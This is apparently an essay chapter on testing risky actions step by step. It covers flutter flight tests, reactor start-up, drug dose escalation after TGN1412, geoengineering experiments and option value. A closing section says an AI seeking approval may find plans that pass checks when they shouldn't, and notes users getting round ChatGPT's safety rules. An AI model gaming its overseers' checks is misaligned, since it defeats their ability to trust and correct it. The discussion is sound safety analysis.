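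The guidance suggests a minimum level of damping for the calculations but deliberately sets none for the flight tests. Testers should instead try to identify a clear trend of damping with speed. If they can't, they should fly as many test points as they judge necessary to be confident that the damping shows no adverse trend.

### A wing built to flutter

Most flutter tests stop well short of flutter, so they can't show how accurate the predictions were. In 2001, NASA engineers flew a small wing until it broke. *A Flight Test to Demonstrate Flutter and Evaluate the Flutterometer* (Lind, Voracek and colleagues, 2002) describes the experiment, called the Aerostructures Test Wing.

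The wing was 18 inches long, weighed 2.66 pounds and flew on a mounting beneath an F-15 fighter. The engineers designed it to flutter at a speed the F-15 could reach safely. They built it from foam, fibreglass and carbon fibre, without large metal parts, so that pieces breaking off would not damage the aircraft.

At each test point, the pilot flew steadily for 30 seconds while sensors recorded the wing's response to turbulence. Six patches that change shape under a voltage then shook the wing at a range of frequencies for up to a minute. The engineers repeated any test point with poor data, but still got usable damping estimates at only 15 of the 21 points.

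One way to predict the flutter speed was to extrapolate the measured damping to zero. The other was a program called the flutterometer, which starts from a theoretical model of the wing. It uses the differences between the model's response and the measured one to estimate how wrong the model could be. It then calculates the lowest speed at which the wing could flutter if the model were wrong by that much.

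The wing fluttered at about 460 knots. The table shows the predictions as the tests progressed. All speeds are in knots of equivalent airspeed, which adjusts for air density.

| Fastest test point so far | Prediction from damping | Flutterometer |
|---|---|---|
| 274 | no reasonable value | 405 |
| about 300 | widely scattered | 405 |
| 356 | first reasonable value | 405 |
| 438 | about 460 | 405 |
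| 445 | 470 | 405 |

The damping barely changed until about 350 knots, three-quarters of the flutter speed, so there was no trend to extrapolate. Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, tried three more methods that use only flight data. Their predictions were also scattered below 350 knots and converged on the correct flutter speed above it.

The flutterometer's first prediction was safe, at 12% below the true flutter speed, but later flights did not improve it. Its designers had never allowed its estimate of the model's error to shrink, in case some test points had failed to reveal a real error. A team that stopped at 405 knots would have avoided losing the wing without learning the speed at which it flutters.

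Lind and colleagues wanted to find the flutter speed and then save the wing. Damping at the last test point suggested that flutter was 25 knots away, but it was about 15. Different ways of extrapolating the same damping data gave predictions that differed by up to 30 knots. The engineers knew that flutter was close, and the pilot accelerated very slowly.

The wing broke about two seconds after flutter began, which was about as long as the control room took to tell the pilot to abort. The F-15 was unharmed.

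Flutter can grow this fast even when the damping is only slightly negative. Suppose a wing swings 16 times a second with a damping ratio of −0.02. Each swing is 13% larger than the last, so unless the wing breaks first, a vibration of 1 millimetre grows to about 56 millimetres in two seconds.

After the flights, the engineers improved the flutterometer so that it could predict the flutter speed to within 10 knots using data from any single test point. But they developed the new version with data from the same flights, when they already knew the flutter speed. It would need to predict the flutter speed of another wing to show that it works.

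An airliner with the same flutter speed of 460 knots could have a design dive speed of at most 400 knots, which leaves a 15% margin. Its testers would stop there, 60 knots short of flutter. They would have far more time to react, but they would have to rely on calculation for the speeds at which this wing lost most of its damping.

### Why damping can give little warning

Flutter often involves two vibrations, such as bending and twisting, that begin to reinforce each other. At low speed they may hardly interact, in which case the damping measured at that speed is little help in predicting what will happen once they do.

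Suppose a wing's damping is 0.08 at 300 knots and 0.06 at 350. A straight line through these values reaches zero, where flutter begins, at 500 knots. If the wing keeps to that line, the engineers have plenty of warning. A second wing has a damping of 0.08 at both 300 and 350 knots, and 0.07 at 400. It flutters at 430 knots because two of its vibrations begin to interact strongly after 400, although a line through the last two values reaches zero only at 750. A pilot accelerating from 400 knots to a planned test point at 450 would therefore encounter flutter on the way.

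Kehoe gives two examples of useful warnings. On a KC-135 with modified wingtips, the damping fell gradually as two vibrations interacted, and the testers stopped in time. On an F-16 carrying missiles, bombs and fuel tanks, a straight line through the damping data closely predicted the start of a limited oscillation that the aircraft could safely reach. But Kehoe doubts that current techniques can predict a sudden loss of damping in time, especially between test points. While the pilot accelerates, the engineers can rely only on live sensor traces and their own experience.

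Algorithms that gradually enlarge a safe set of actions avoid this problem by assuming a limit on how fast safety can change. For damping, that limit would have to allow very rapid change, since an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots of airspeed. The steps would then be too small to be practical.

The warning also depends on shaking the aircraft hard enough, because a weak test can make an unstable aircraft look stable. In 1986, a Transavia PL12 showed no flutter in a test that relied on control movements and ordinary turbulence, but on a later flight in rough weather its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently. In a 1950s test, rudder movements did not set off flutter at one speed, but small rockets did at a speed 5 knots lower.

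### Raising the power of a reactor

In a nuclear reactor, each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions. If one fission leads on average to k more, the chain reaction dies away when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. When k is exactly 1, the reaction sustains itself and the reactor is critical. Reactivity, defined as (k − 1)/k, measures how far the reactor is from critical. In the type of reactor described here, operators adjust reactivity with control rods and boron dissolved in the cooling water, both of which absorb neutrons.

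Operators can predict the critical point before reaching it. A neutron source keeps a few fissions going while k is below 1, and each source neutron leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 20 when it is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99. The count rises steeply near the critical point, but its inverse falls to zero in nearly a straight line if each step changes k by the same amount.

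Suppose the operators dilute the boron, and the inverse count falls to 0.6 of its starting value after a reduction of 100 parts per million (ppm) and to 0.2 after 200 ppm. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 250 ppm, so the operators know where to slow down. In practice the plot can curve, for example because of where the detectors are, but the operators, unlike the flutter engineers, have a reason to expect a straight line.

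Once the reactor is critical, operators keep it at very low power and compare its behaviour with the designers' predictions. They repeat these tests after every refuelling, because the new fuel changes the core. iTeh Standards' *ISO 18077:2022* (2022), a summary of the international standard, lists four things to confirm: the balance of reactivity, the means of controlling it, the distribution of power in the core and the ability to shut the reactor down.

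One US plant's criteria, on file with the nuclear regulator, set a review limit and an acceptance limit for many of the tests. If a result falls outside the review limit, engineers look for errors in the data or the prediction. The acceptance limit concerns whether the core is fit to operate.

| Test at low power | Review limit | Acceptance limit |
|---|---|---|
| Boron level at which the reactor is critical with all rods out | within 50 ppm of prediction | within 100 ppm of prediction |
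| Effect of temperature on reactivity | within 3 pcm per degree of prediction | negative in the operating range |
| Combined strength of the measured rods | within 10% of prediction | less than 10% weaker than predicted |
| Time for the rods to drop | consistent with past results | 1.8 seconds |

One pcm is a reactivity of 0.00001. "Strength" means how much reactivity the rods remove. If operators already know the strength of one group of rods, they can find the strength of another by inserting one group and withdrawing the other until the reactor is critical again.

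The limits on rod strength show the difference between checking a model and checking safety. If the rods are 20% stronger than predicted, the model is wrong and the engineers need to find out why, but the rods can still shut the reactor down. The acceptance limit therefore applies only to rods that are too weak. The temperature limit works similarly. A negative temperature effect means heating the core slows the reaction, so an unplanned rise in power tends to limit itself.

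The plant's review committee must consider any result outside a review limit before the reactor reaches full power. Operators then raise the power in stages. ISO's revised standard (2022) makes explicit that testing at each stage should begin only after acceptable results at the previous one. Outside inspectors can also check the decisions. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *AP1000 Startup Test Inspections*, a procedure for one reactor design, inspectors watch tests and determine whether the plant evaluates the results against the acceptance criteria.

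At low power, the core produces little heat, so a wrong prediction does little damage. The tests measure the same quantities that engineers use to calculate what would happen in an accident, so engineers can find out that the control rods are too weak without causing an accident. However, the tests do not check the accident calculation itself, and a core with the right rod strength could still behave unexpectedly if the cooling failed.

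### Raising the dose of a drug

Researchers testing a new drug in people for the first time usually give a low dose to a small group, review the results and give the next group more. Cancer trials often use a fixed rule known as 3+3. The doctors first define which side effects are too severe, then treat three patients at a time:

- If none of the three has a severe side effect, the next group gets a higher dose.
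- If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the doctors go higher only if none of those three has one.
- If two or more patients at the same dose do, the doctors stop raising the dose.

If the true chance of a severe side effect is p, the chance of going on to the next dose is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² · (1 − p)³.

The probability that the rule continues to the next dose is 91% if the current dose seriously harms 10% of patients, 49% if it harms 30%, and 17% if it harms half. The rule is easy to follow, but it uses only the results at the current dose and no prediction about the next one.

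A model-based drug trial uses the results from every dose tested so far to choose the next dose. In the continual reassessment method, doctors choose a family of curves that relate dose to the risk of severe side effects. After each patient or group, they update the probability of each curve and give the next patients the dose whose estimated risk is closest to a target.

Suppose the target is 25%, the trial has reached dose 2, and there are two equally likely curves. On the mild curve the risk is 10% at dose 2 and 20% at dose 3. On the steep curve it is 30% and 50%. If three patients take dose 2 without a severe side effect, the probability of the mild curve rises to

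0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.7³) = 68%.

The estimated risk is now 16% at dose 2 and 30% at dose 3. Dose 3's risk is closer to the target, so the next patients receive that dose. If one of the three patients had had a severe side effect, the probability of the mild curve would have fallen to 36%. The estimated risks would have been 23% at dose 2 and 39% at dose 3, and the trial would have stayed at dose 2.

This method is a small world model that the doctors correct as they go. Like other extrapolations, it has a weakness: the results at dose 2 affect the estimate for dose 3 only through the assumed curves. If the drug has a threshold between the two doses and neither curve includes it, three good results at dose 2 will make the doctors more confident about dose 3, even though those results don't show what happens above the threshold.

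A target risk of 25% may be acceptable for patients with advanced cancer, but not for healthy volunteers. Doctors testing drugs on volunteers look for milder signs of harm, such as changes in blood tests, and rely more on judgement. When European regulators consulted on their guidance, EFPIA, an association of drug companies, opposed a single formula for all first trials and argued that the safeguards should depend on the risk of the particular drug.

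### TGN1412: the first step was too large

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to the receptor CD28. Its first human trial began on 13 March 2006 at Northwick Park Hospital in London, and the Royal Statistical Society (2007) reviewed the trial.

Eight healthy men took part, six receiving the drug and two a placebo. The dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, 1/500 of a dose that had caused no apparent harm in monkeys. Staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart, so the last man's began little more than an hour after the first.

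All six men who received the drug became severely ill. The NZ Herald reported that they needed life support and that one lost his toes and some of his fingers. It said the men reacted within minutes, while the doctors who treated them reported that the reaction developed within 90 minutes. On either account, the trial's schedule left too little time to learn from the first man before treating the others.

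The dose was small compared with the animal tests, but its effect on the receptors was not. The share of receptors that a drug occupies is roughly

c / (c + K),

where c is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration that occupies half the receptors. By later estimates, c was about ten times K just after the infusion, so the drug occupied about 10/11, or 91%, of the receptors. A dose 500 times as high would have occupied 99.98%. Dividing the dose by 500 therefore reduced the share of occupied receptors by only 9 percentage points. To occupy only 10%, the researchers would have had to divide the dose they gave by another 90.

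High occupancy had not harmed the monkeys, because CD28 works differently in monkeys and people. The UK government set up an expert group under Gordon Duff to investigate. As Science|Business reported in *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial*, the group concluded that the animal and laboratory studies had met the regulations but had not predicted a safe human dose. A team of 20 researchers at a national laboratory then took six months to reproduce the reaction in human cells outside the body. A test based on human cells allowed researchers to resume trials of the drug in 2014, at much lower doses.

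### What Europe changed

Before the TGN1412 accident, researchers commonly set the first dose by taking the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and dividing it by a safety factor. European guidance now also calls for an estimate of the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people (the MABEL). For TGN1412, this would have given a much lower starting dose. The estimate is still a prediction, but it uses evidence of how the drug acts on human cells as well as whether animals looked healthy.

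The guidance also changed the timing of doses. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reported the Duff group's recommendation of sentinel dosing, in which one person receives the first dose and nobody else is treated until a reaction has had time to develop. If staff at Northwick Park had given the drug to one man and waited a day, the same dose would probably have harmed one man instead of six.

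In a second accident, in January 2016, one volunteer died and others became seriously ill in a drug trial in Rennes, France. Earlier volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams without serious harm, but the people harmed were in a group taking 50 milligrams every day. This exposed a different weakness, because the single doses had not shown what repeated doses would do. Staff also did not stop the trial quickly enough after the first sign of trouble, and gave the rest of the group another dose the morning after the first man entered hospital.

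The European Medicines Agency (EMA) revised its guidance on first-in-human trials in 2017. According to EMA's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials*, the guidance covers the first dose, later increases, the maximum dose and the criteria for stopping. It also provides for continuing review of safety data and rules on moving to the next dose. EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* has separate sections on precautions between treating people in the same group and between treating one group and the next. Both kinds of precaution are necessary because a review between groups can't protect the second person in the first group.

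### When stepwise testing works

The table compares the three procedures.

| | Flutter test | Reactor start-up | First human trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team predicts | speed at which damping reaches zero | reactivity, rod strength and distribution of power | a dose with little or no effect, and the risk at higher doses |
| What it measures | damping at each speed | the predicted quantities, at low power | side effects, blood tests and drug levels |
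| What permits the next step | adequate damping now and, by extrapolation, at the next speed | results within limits set beforehand | review of the people treated so far |
| What stops the test | damping that is too low or falling too fast | a result outside the limits; the rods can then shut the reactor down | a reaction named in the stopping rules |

Stepwise testing works best when a measurable warning comes before failure, good theory connects each step to the next, and testers can stop faster than harm develops.

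Reactor start-up comes closest to meeting all three conditions. The neutron count rises well before the reactor is critical, theory explains how it should rise, and the rods drop in under two seconds. But if reactivity exceeds roughly 0.6%, power can rise too fast for the rods to prevent damage, so operators still have to approach the critical point slowly.

In NASA's test, the warning came late, but near the end the damping data predicted the flutter speed fairly well. The engineers lost the wing because they couldn't stop in time.

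In the TGN1412 trial, the theory failed first. The researchers had tested higher doses in monkeys, but the step from monkeys to people was much larger than the 500-fold safety factor made it appear. They then could not stop in time, because nobody could quickly remove the antibody from a volunteer's blood and the ten-minute gaps between volunteers were too short to protect the others. The trial also began at a dose that was already dangerous. A much lower one might have produced a mild reaction that served as a warning.

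A team that can't meet one of the conditions can sometimes compensate. The NASA engineers couldn't stop flutter, so they made the wing cheap and harmless to lose. Doctors can't take back an injection, so they now give it to one person and wait. If a warning may come too late, the team can stop well short of the predicted limit, as airliner testers do. These remedies require, respectively, an acceptable loss, enough time to wait, and a prediction of the limit that is not too far wrong.

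## What can be learned about an action that cannot be tried?

Stepwise testing needs a first step that is small, harmless and informative. Some actions don't have one, for any of four reasons.

| Why a small test fails | Example | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The effect appears only at full size | Vaccinating enough people to end an epidemic | Vaccinating 1% of a town doesn't show whether the epidemic would end |
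| Even the smallest version is irreversible | Publishing instructions for a weapon | One reader is enough to spread them |
| The effect outlasts any test | Burying nuclear waste for 10,000 years | A ten-year test can't show whether the containers will last |
| There is only one system and no second attempt | Giving a country a new constitution | Nobody can see how the country would have fared without it |

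A team with only one system can still test an action by switching it on and off, as with the tank's valve, unless the first attempt would permanently change the system.

### Why critics said only full scale would do

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. The most studied form is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft or balloons would release reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere. Researchers study it mainly with climate models, according to *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science office. Anyone who decided to cool the planet this way would rely on those models' interventional predictions.

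A small release of particles into the stratosphere undoes itself, because the particles typically fall out within 12 to 18 months (Roberts, 2026, *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*). But the other three reasons apply: there is only one climate, parts of the ocean take centuries to adjust, and a few tonnes of particles don't behave like a planet-wide cloud.

In 2010, critics argued that nobody could test stratospheric injection without doing it at full scale. They accepted that a small experiment could test the nozzles and show how particles form in clean air during the first minutes or hours. But a lasting cloud would need regular top-ups. According to the theory, sulphur released into an existing cloud makes its particles grow larger than those that volcanoes usually produce. Larger particles cool the Earth less effectively.

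A droplet with twice the radius contains eight times as much material but blocks only four times the area, so each tonne shades roughly half as much. The planners would then need more sulphur for the same cooling, and the extra sulphur could make the droplets larger still. To measure this effect, researchers would have to keep a cloud in place, but winds would carry it well beyond any test area. The critics' simulations, together with evidence from past eruptions, suggested that even sulphur released only over the Arctic would cause cooling as far south as 30°N and weaken the summer monsoons in Africa and Asia.

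They also argued that the effect of a small injection would be lost in the natural variation of the weather. In 1991, Mount Pinatubo put 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the planet cooled by about 0.5 °C the next year. Kasatochi released 1.5 million tonnes in 2008 and Sarychev about 2 million in 2009, and neither had a measurable effect on the climate. If cooling is proportional to the amount released, Sarychev would have cooled the planet by about 0.05 °C, less than the usual difference from one year to the next.

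Offsetting global warming for a few decades would take about 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, according to the simulations available in 2010. In some of them, this amount also reduced summer rain in Africa and Asia enough to threaten the food and water supplies of more than 2 billion people. With much less sulphur dioxide, nobody could distinguish an effect on the monsoon from ordinary variation, so a test could not reveal this harm without causing it.

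Ending such a test would be difficult too. If the injections stopped suddenly, the climate would warm much faster than if they had never begun. A large programme that has been holding temperatures down for years therefore can't be reversed as easily as a small release.

### What a smaller test could show

In *Can we test geoengineering?* (2011), MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues calculated how much researchers could learn from a test below full scale. They ran twelve 500-year simulations with a climate model from the UK Met Office, varying the strength of the sun in regular cycles of 2 to 64 years. In a real test, this would mean switching the injections on and off every few years to separate their effect from gradual global warming.

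They measured the size of a test by its radiative forcing, the change it makes to the Earth's energy balance. A doubling of carbon dioxide has a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre. The standard error of the measured response, as a share of the response itself, is

1 / (s · u · √N),

where u is the forcing, N is the number of years, and s expresses how clearly the effect stands out from natural variation. In this model, s is 0.83 for global temperature but only 0.27 for rainfall in India. After 20 years at 1 watt, the error is therefore about 27% for global temperature. For Indian rainfall, it's still about 52% after 50 years. For the same accuracy, a test with half the forcing takes four times as long.

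At a forcing of 0.4 watts per square metre, roughly a tenth of that from a doubling of carbon dioxide, a ten-year test has an error about 95% as large as the effect. It could still rule out some extreme values of the transient response, which is the change in global temperature when the forcing builds up over about 70 years to that of a doubling. MacMynowski and colleagues conclude with 90% confidence that the true transient response would be no more than 1.5 °C above the test's estimate. If the estimate were 2 °C, a response above 3.5 °C would be unlikely.

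That margin may be optimistic. A one-sided 90% limit is 1.28 standard errors, and the model's transient response to carbon dioxide is 2.2 °C. Applying the paper's formula to this response gives 1.28 × 0.95 × 2.2, or about 2.7 °C.

### Effects that a short test hides

A short test can also be accurate about the response it measures and uninformative about the eventual one. A simple model of a planet's temperature shows how:

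C · dT/dt = F − λT.

Here T is the change in temperature, F is the forcing, C is the amount of heat needed to warm the planet by one degree, and λ is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. At first T is close to zero, so it changes at a rate of about F/C whatever λ is, but it eventually settles at F/λ.

Suppose two planets both have C = 20, with time measured in years, and someone dims their suns by 1 watt per square metre. λ is 1 on one planet and 0.5 on the other. After two years they have cooled by 0.095 and 0.098 °C, a difference too small to detect against natural variation. They eventually cool by 1 and 2 °C.

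The Earth is an easier case than this example because its atmosphere and upper ocean adjust within a few years. MacMynowski and colleagues expect a test to reveal the effects of clouds, snow and water vapour, which respond quickly, but not those of slow changes in ocean circulation. They multiply the response in a four-year cycle by about 3.5, a number taken from the climate model, to convert it into the transient response. They acknowledge that this number may depend on how sensitive the climate is, which is part of what the test is meant to measure.

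Rainfall has the opposite problem, because a short test can exaggerate the effect of a lasting change. Per degree of temperature change, India's rainfall responded about six times as strongly in a 2-year cycle as in a 64-year cycle. Land cools faster than the sea, and the temperature difference between them influences the monsoon. A brief dimming therefore disturbs the monsoon more per degree of global cooling than a lasting one would. A team that ran a 2-year cycle and scaled up the result could abandon the plan over a predicted drought that sustained injection wouldn't cause. MacMynowski and colleagues recommend avoiding such short cycles.

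### What each side established

The two arguments concern different parts of the prediction. MacMynowski and colleagues showed, in one climate model, that a test below full scale could limit the range of plausible responses to a known amount of dimming. They dimmed the sun directly instead of simulating how droplets grow, which they treat as a separate problem, so the critics' point about droplets stands.

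Even in a test at 1 watt per square metre, detecting a local change in temperature would take more than 50 years over most of the planet, and detecting a change in rainfall would take longer. A farmer whose crops failed during the test could not find out whether the test was the cause.

The proposed experiment isn't small in the ordinary sense either, because it would affect everyone on Earth. MacMynowski and colleagues accept that one could accurately call it "sub-scale deployment".

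Researchers would also need to confirm that the particles were reflecting as much sunlight as planned. In *Detection limits of albedo changes induced by climate engineering*, Seidel, Feingold and colleagues (2014) used satellite records from 2000 to 2012 to estimate the smallest detectable change in albedo, the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects. With five years of earlier records, a sudden and lasting global increase of 0.002 would have a 95% chance of being detected within a year. That increase is equivalent to about 0.7 watts per square metre, nearly twice the forcing in the ten-year test, so satellites might miss such a test in its first year. To be detected, a three-month experiment along the equator would have to raise the albedo there by about 0.03, three times as much as Pinatubo did.

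### Outdoor experiments in 2026

Current experiments are far below this size. POST classes releases of between a kilogram and a tonne as small-scale and releases of up to 1,000 tonnes as intermediate. Sarychev, which had no measurable effect on the climate, released about 2,000 times as much as the largest intermediate release. According to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*, researchers have completed two outdoor experiments with small releases of aerosols since 2008, one in Russia and one in the UK. Others were cancelled because of public opposition.

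In the largest public programme that POST describes, the British government-sponsored funding body ARIA is spending £56.8 million, mostly on indoor work and modelling. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* lists five outdoor experiments.

| Experiment | Status | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping seawater onto Arctic ice in Canada | Began in January 2026 on 0.1 square kilometres | Whether the ice gets thicker |
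| Spraying seawater over the Great Barrier Reef | Continues an earlier Australian project | Whether the spray makes clouds more reflective |
| Spraying seawater in the UK | Not before 2028 | How the spray drifts, and perhaps later its effect on clouds |
| Electrically charging fog in the UK | Winter 2027, if approved | How charge affects the droplets |
| Exposing milligrams of mineral dust in the stratosphere | In planning | How the dust ages; the container releases none of it |

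ARIA requires the effects of every experiment to disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. This keeps the experiments safe, but it also means none of them can show how the climate responds to years of cooling.

On 17 October 2026, a balloon launched from northern Sweden carried a German student experiment on how calcium carbonate dust changes sunlight in the stratosphere, according to *Von Mikroplastik in der Luft bis zum Strahlenschutz mit Pilzen* (2026), a press release from the German space agency. The US-Israeli company Stardust Solutions intended to begin releasing its own reflective particles in 2026, according to *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, by the campaign group Geoengineering Monitor.

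Opponents of solar geoengineering still use the argument from 2010. Church (2026), in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*, says that the impacts cannot be tested without prolonged, large-scale use, and calls for a permanent ban. She reports that the Council of the European Union called in April for a moratorium on deployment. In May, a United Nations Environment Programme paper also stressed that small outdoor experiments can reveal little, but recommended more research.

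Few rules were written for the experiments that fall between a brief spray and full deployment. *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments* (Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues, 2026) describes fourteen plausible types and divides them into three phases. Researchers could run the near-phase experiments under current rules. Intermediate experiments are technically feasible but would probably cross regulatory thresholds, and the most distant ones would need new forms of governance. SilverLining's *A Framework for Sunlight Reflection Field Research* describes a plan for brightening clouds over the sea, with six stages of increasing size and a decision after each about whether to continue. Aircraft testers use the same approach, but it leaves untested any effects that appear only beyond the last stage.

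### Testing the parts

The experiments in ARIA's programme are component tests. When a team can't try the whole action, it can divide the predicted effect into steps and test some of them separately. For stratospheric injection, a simple version is

cooling = tonnes released × sunlight reflected per tonne × cooling per unit of reflected sunlight.

It is usually best to test the most uncertain step first. Suppose sunlight reflected per tonne is uncertain by a factor of 2 and the climate's response by a factor of 1.3. If the two errors are independent, the predicted cooling is uncertain by a factor of about 2.1. Learning the climate's response exactly would reduce this only to 2, while narrowing the uncertainty in reflected sunlight to a factor of 1.2 would reduce it to about 1.4. The example is plausible, since Roberts reports that researchers still disagree by a factor of two about basic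 aerosol physics.

A component test can rule out an action if the component fails. If mineral dust darkens after a few weeks in the stratosphere, researchers can reject it without releasing any. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the action would work, because the component may behave differently in the complete system. Dust in a container is exposed to the real stratosphere but probably doesn't collide and clump as it would in a drifting cloud.

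The team must also have listed every step. The formula above leaves out any effect on the ozone layer, so someone could measure every quantity in it perfectly and still miss that harm. Component tests therefore work best when engineers understand how the parts fit together, as they do when they measure the strength of a reactor's control rods at low power.

If even the smallest version of an action is irreversible, component tests may be the only experiments available. Biologists who test a self-spreading organism in a greenhouse can reject it if it reproduces too quickly, but they can't observe how it would compete with wild species that aren't there.

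### Looking for something similar that already happened

A natural analogue is an event that resembles the proposed action, as a volcanic eruption resembles stratospheric injection. Nobody decides when a volcano erupts, so human choices don't confound its effects the way the operators' habits confounded the tank's logs. Other causes can still coincide with an eruption. When Pinatubo's cloud spread, an El Niño was under way. This periodic warming of the Pacific tends to weaken the Indian monsoon, so the eruption may not account for all the rain that Asia lost in 1992.

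Doherty, Diamond and colleagues (2026) conclude that natural analogues have limited direct applicability to solar geoengineering. An eruption is a single pulse, and Pinatubo's cloud fell out of the atmosphere before the climate had fully responded. It therefore caused less cooling than a permanent cloud of the same thickness would, but a greater loss of rain for each degree of cooling. It also provides no evidence about how droplets would grow over years of repeated injections.

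An analogue is more useful for testing the model than for predicting the action directly. Modellers can enter the sulphur from Pinatubo's eruption into a climate model and check whether it reproduces the cooling and recovery that followed. A model that can't do this is a poor guide to deliberate injection. MacMynowski and colleagues say that success would increase confidence in predictions for a permanent cloud, though they warn against treating the eruption as directly equivalent to one.

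The next large eruption could be a better test than Pinatubo, because modellers already know Pinatubo's effects. They could publish their programs in advance, enter the measured amount of sulphur as soon as the volcano erupts, and record the predicted temperature and rainfall before the effects appear. This would test an interventional prediction even though nobody would have intervened. The instruments would have to be ready beforehand, and nobody knows how long the wait will be.

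### What established theory can rule out

Sometimes a general law limits the outcome so tightly that a test is unnecessary. However long the operators leave the tank's valve open, the gauge can't fall below zero, which is the pressure of the outside air. If the equipment downstream could withstand zero, the operators would not need to test for damage from low pressure. But the equipment fails below 2 bar, so this limit doesn't rule out damage.

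Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, scientists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, considered whether the explosion could start a fusion reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. If the explosion heated the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, the heat released might make neighbouring nuclei fuse too. A smaller test would have offered no protection, because a self-sustaining reaction would have spread beyond it.

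The physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. The 1945 test had relied on earlier calculations of the same kind. The physicists compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. Nobody had measured the rate of fusion well, so they assumed a high one. Even at that rate, the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature, so the reaction would die out.

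This argument holds even if the model of the explosion is inaccurate, as long as the true gains are no higher than the assumed ones and the true losses are no lower. If the gains are lower or the losses higher than assumed, the action is safer than calculated. Even so, the report called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

A bound can still fail if it leaves out a mechanism. In 1954, the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, expected an explosion of about 6 megatons. They had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as almost inert, but it took part in the reaction, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. Their figure was a prediction, not an upper limit, but the same kind of omission could make an upper limit too low.

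The possibility of a mistake often matters more than the risk that the calculation reports. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of disaster is 1%. The total risk is then

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the reported figure. Refining the calculation to one in a trillion would hardly change this. Asking a second team to look for flaws, or to reach the same bound by a different route, could reduce the risk much more.

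Solar geoengineering has no comparable bound. Physics limits how much sunlight a cloud of known particles can reflect, but no general law guarantees that the monsoon will continue despite the cooling.

### When is it worth waiting?

If these substitutes leave too much uncertainty, the team can delay the action in the hope of learning more. In a 1974 paper, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed decisions about developing natural areas that may be impossible to restore. They showed that when an action is irreversible and better information may arrive later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

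Suppose an irreversible action has a 90% chance of gaining 40 and a 10% chance of losing 200. Delaying it loses 5, including any benefits missed in the meantime.

| Choice | If the action is good (90%) | If it is harmful (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 40 | −200 | 16 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 35 | −5 | 31 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then act | 35 | −205 | 11 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |

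Acting now looks worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 200 = 16. A delay that reveals the truth raises the expected value to 0.9 × 40 − 5 = 31, because the team can then avoid the loss of 200. If the delay reveals nothing, the team faces the same gamble and has lost 5 by waiting.

Most delays provide partial information. If the team detects a harmful action with probability d and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 11 + 20d. This exceeds 16, the value of acting now, only if d is above 25%. At d = 50%, waiting is worth 21. If the team also wrongly rejects a good action 10% of the time, that falls to 17.4, only slightly better than acting now.

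This result depends on the action being irreversible. If the team could stop a harmful action after losing 20 instead of 200, acting now would be worth 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 20 = 34, more than waiting for perfect information. The result also depends on the estimated probabilities, and it is of little use if the possible loss has no upper limit.

Before delaying, the team should therefore identify where new information will come from. If an effect appears only at full size, more years of small tests may leave d close to zero. Waiting can still help if researchers are improving the theory, testing an uncertain component or preparing to study a natural analogue. If the effect is slow, the team can learn from waiting only if someone has already taken a similar action and is still measuring the results.

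For solar geoengineering, waiting could bring better measurements of particles and perhaps another large eruption, but it won't show how droplets grow in a cloud that nobody creates. The simple example also leaves out the time needed for testing. MacMynowski and colleagues point out that governments that want the option of cooling the planet by 2050 would need to begin large tests decades earlier or decide without the results. Waiting too long to test could therefore leave them with the same gamble and less time to prepare for it.

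## What changes when an AI chooses the actions to be checked?

People usually compare a handful of options when they choose an action to test. An AI that plans with a world model may compare millions, so it is likely to find one whose outcome the model predicts badly. The tank behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, but an AI that gains from having its plans approved may also find plans that pass the test when they shouldn't.

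### Proofs about a model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone can't justify trusting a highly capable AI, because testers may miss a failure. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, and users found ways around its safety rules within a day of its release. The paper wants developers to provide a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

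- The world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions.
- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the AI's behaviour meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI itself can remain a black box, since the verifier only needs to check what it does.

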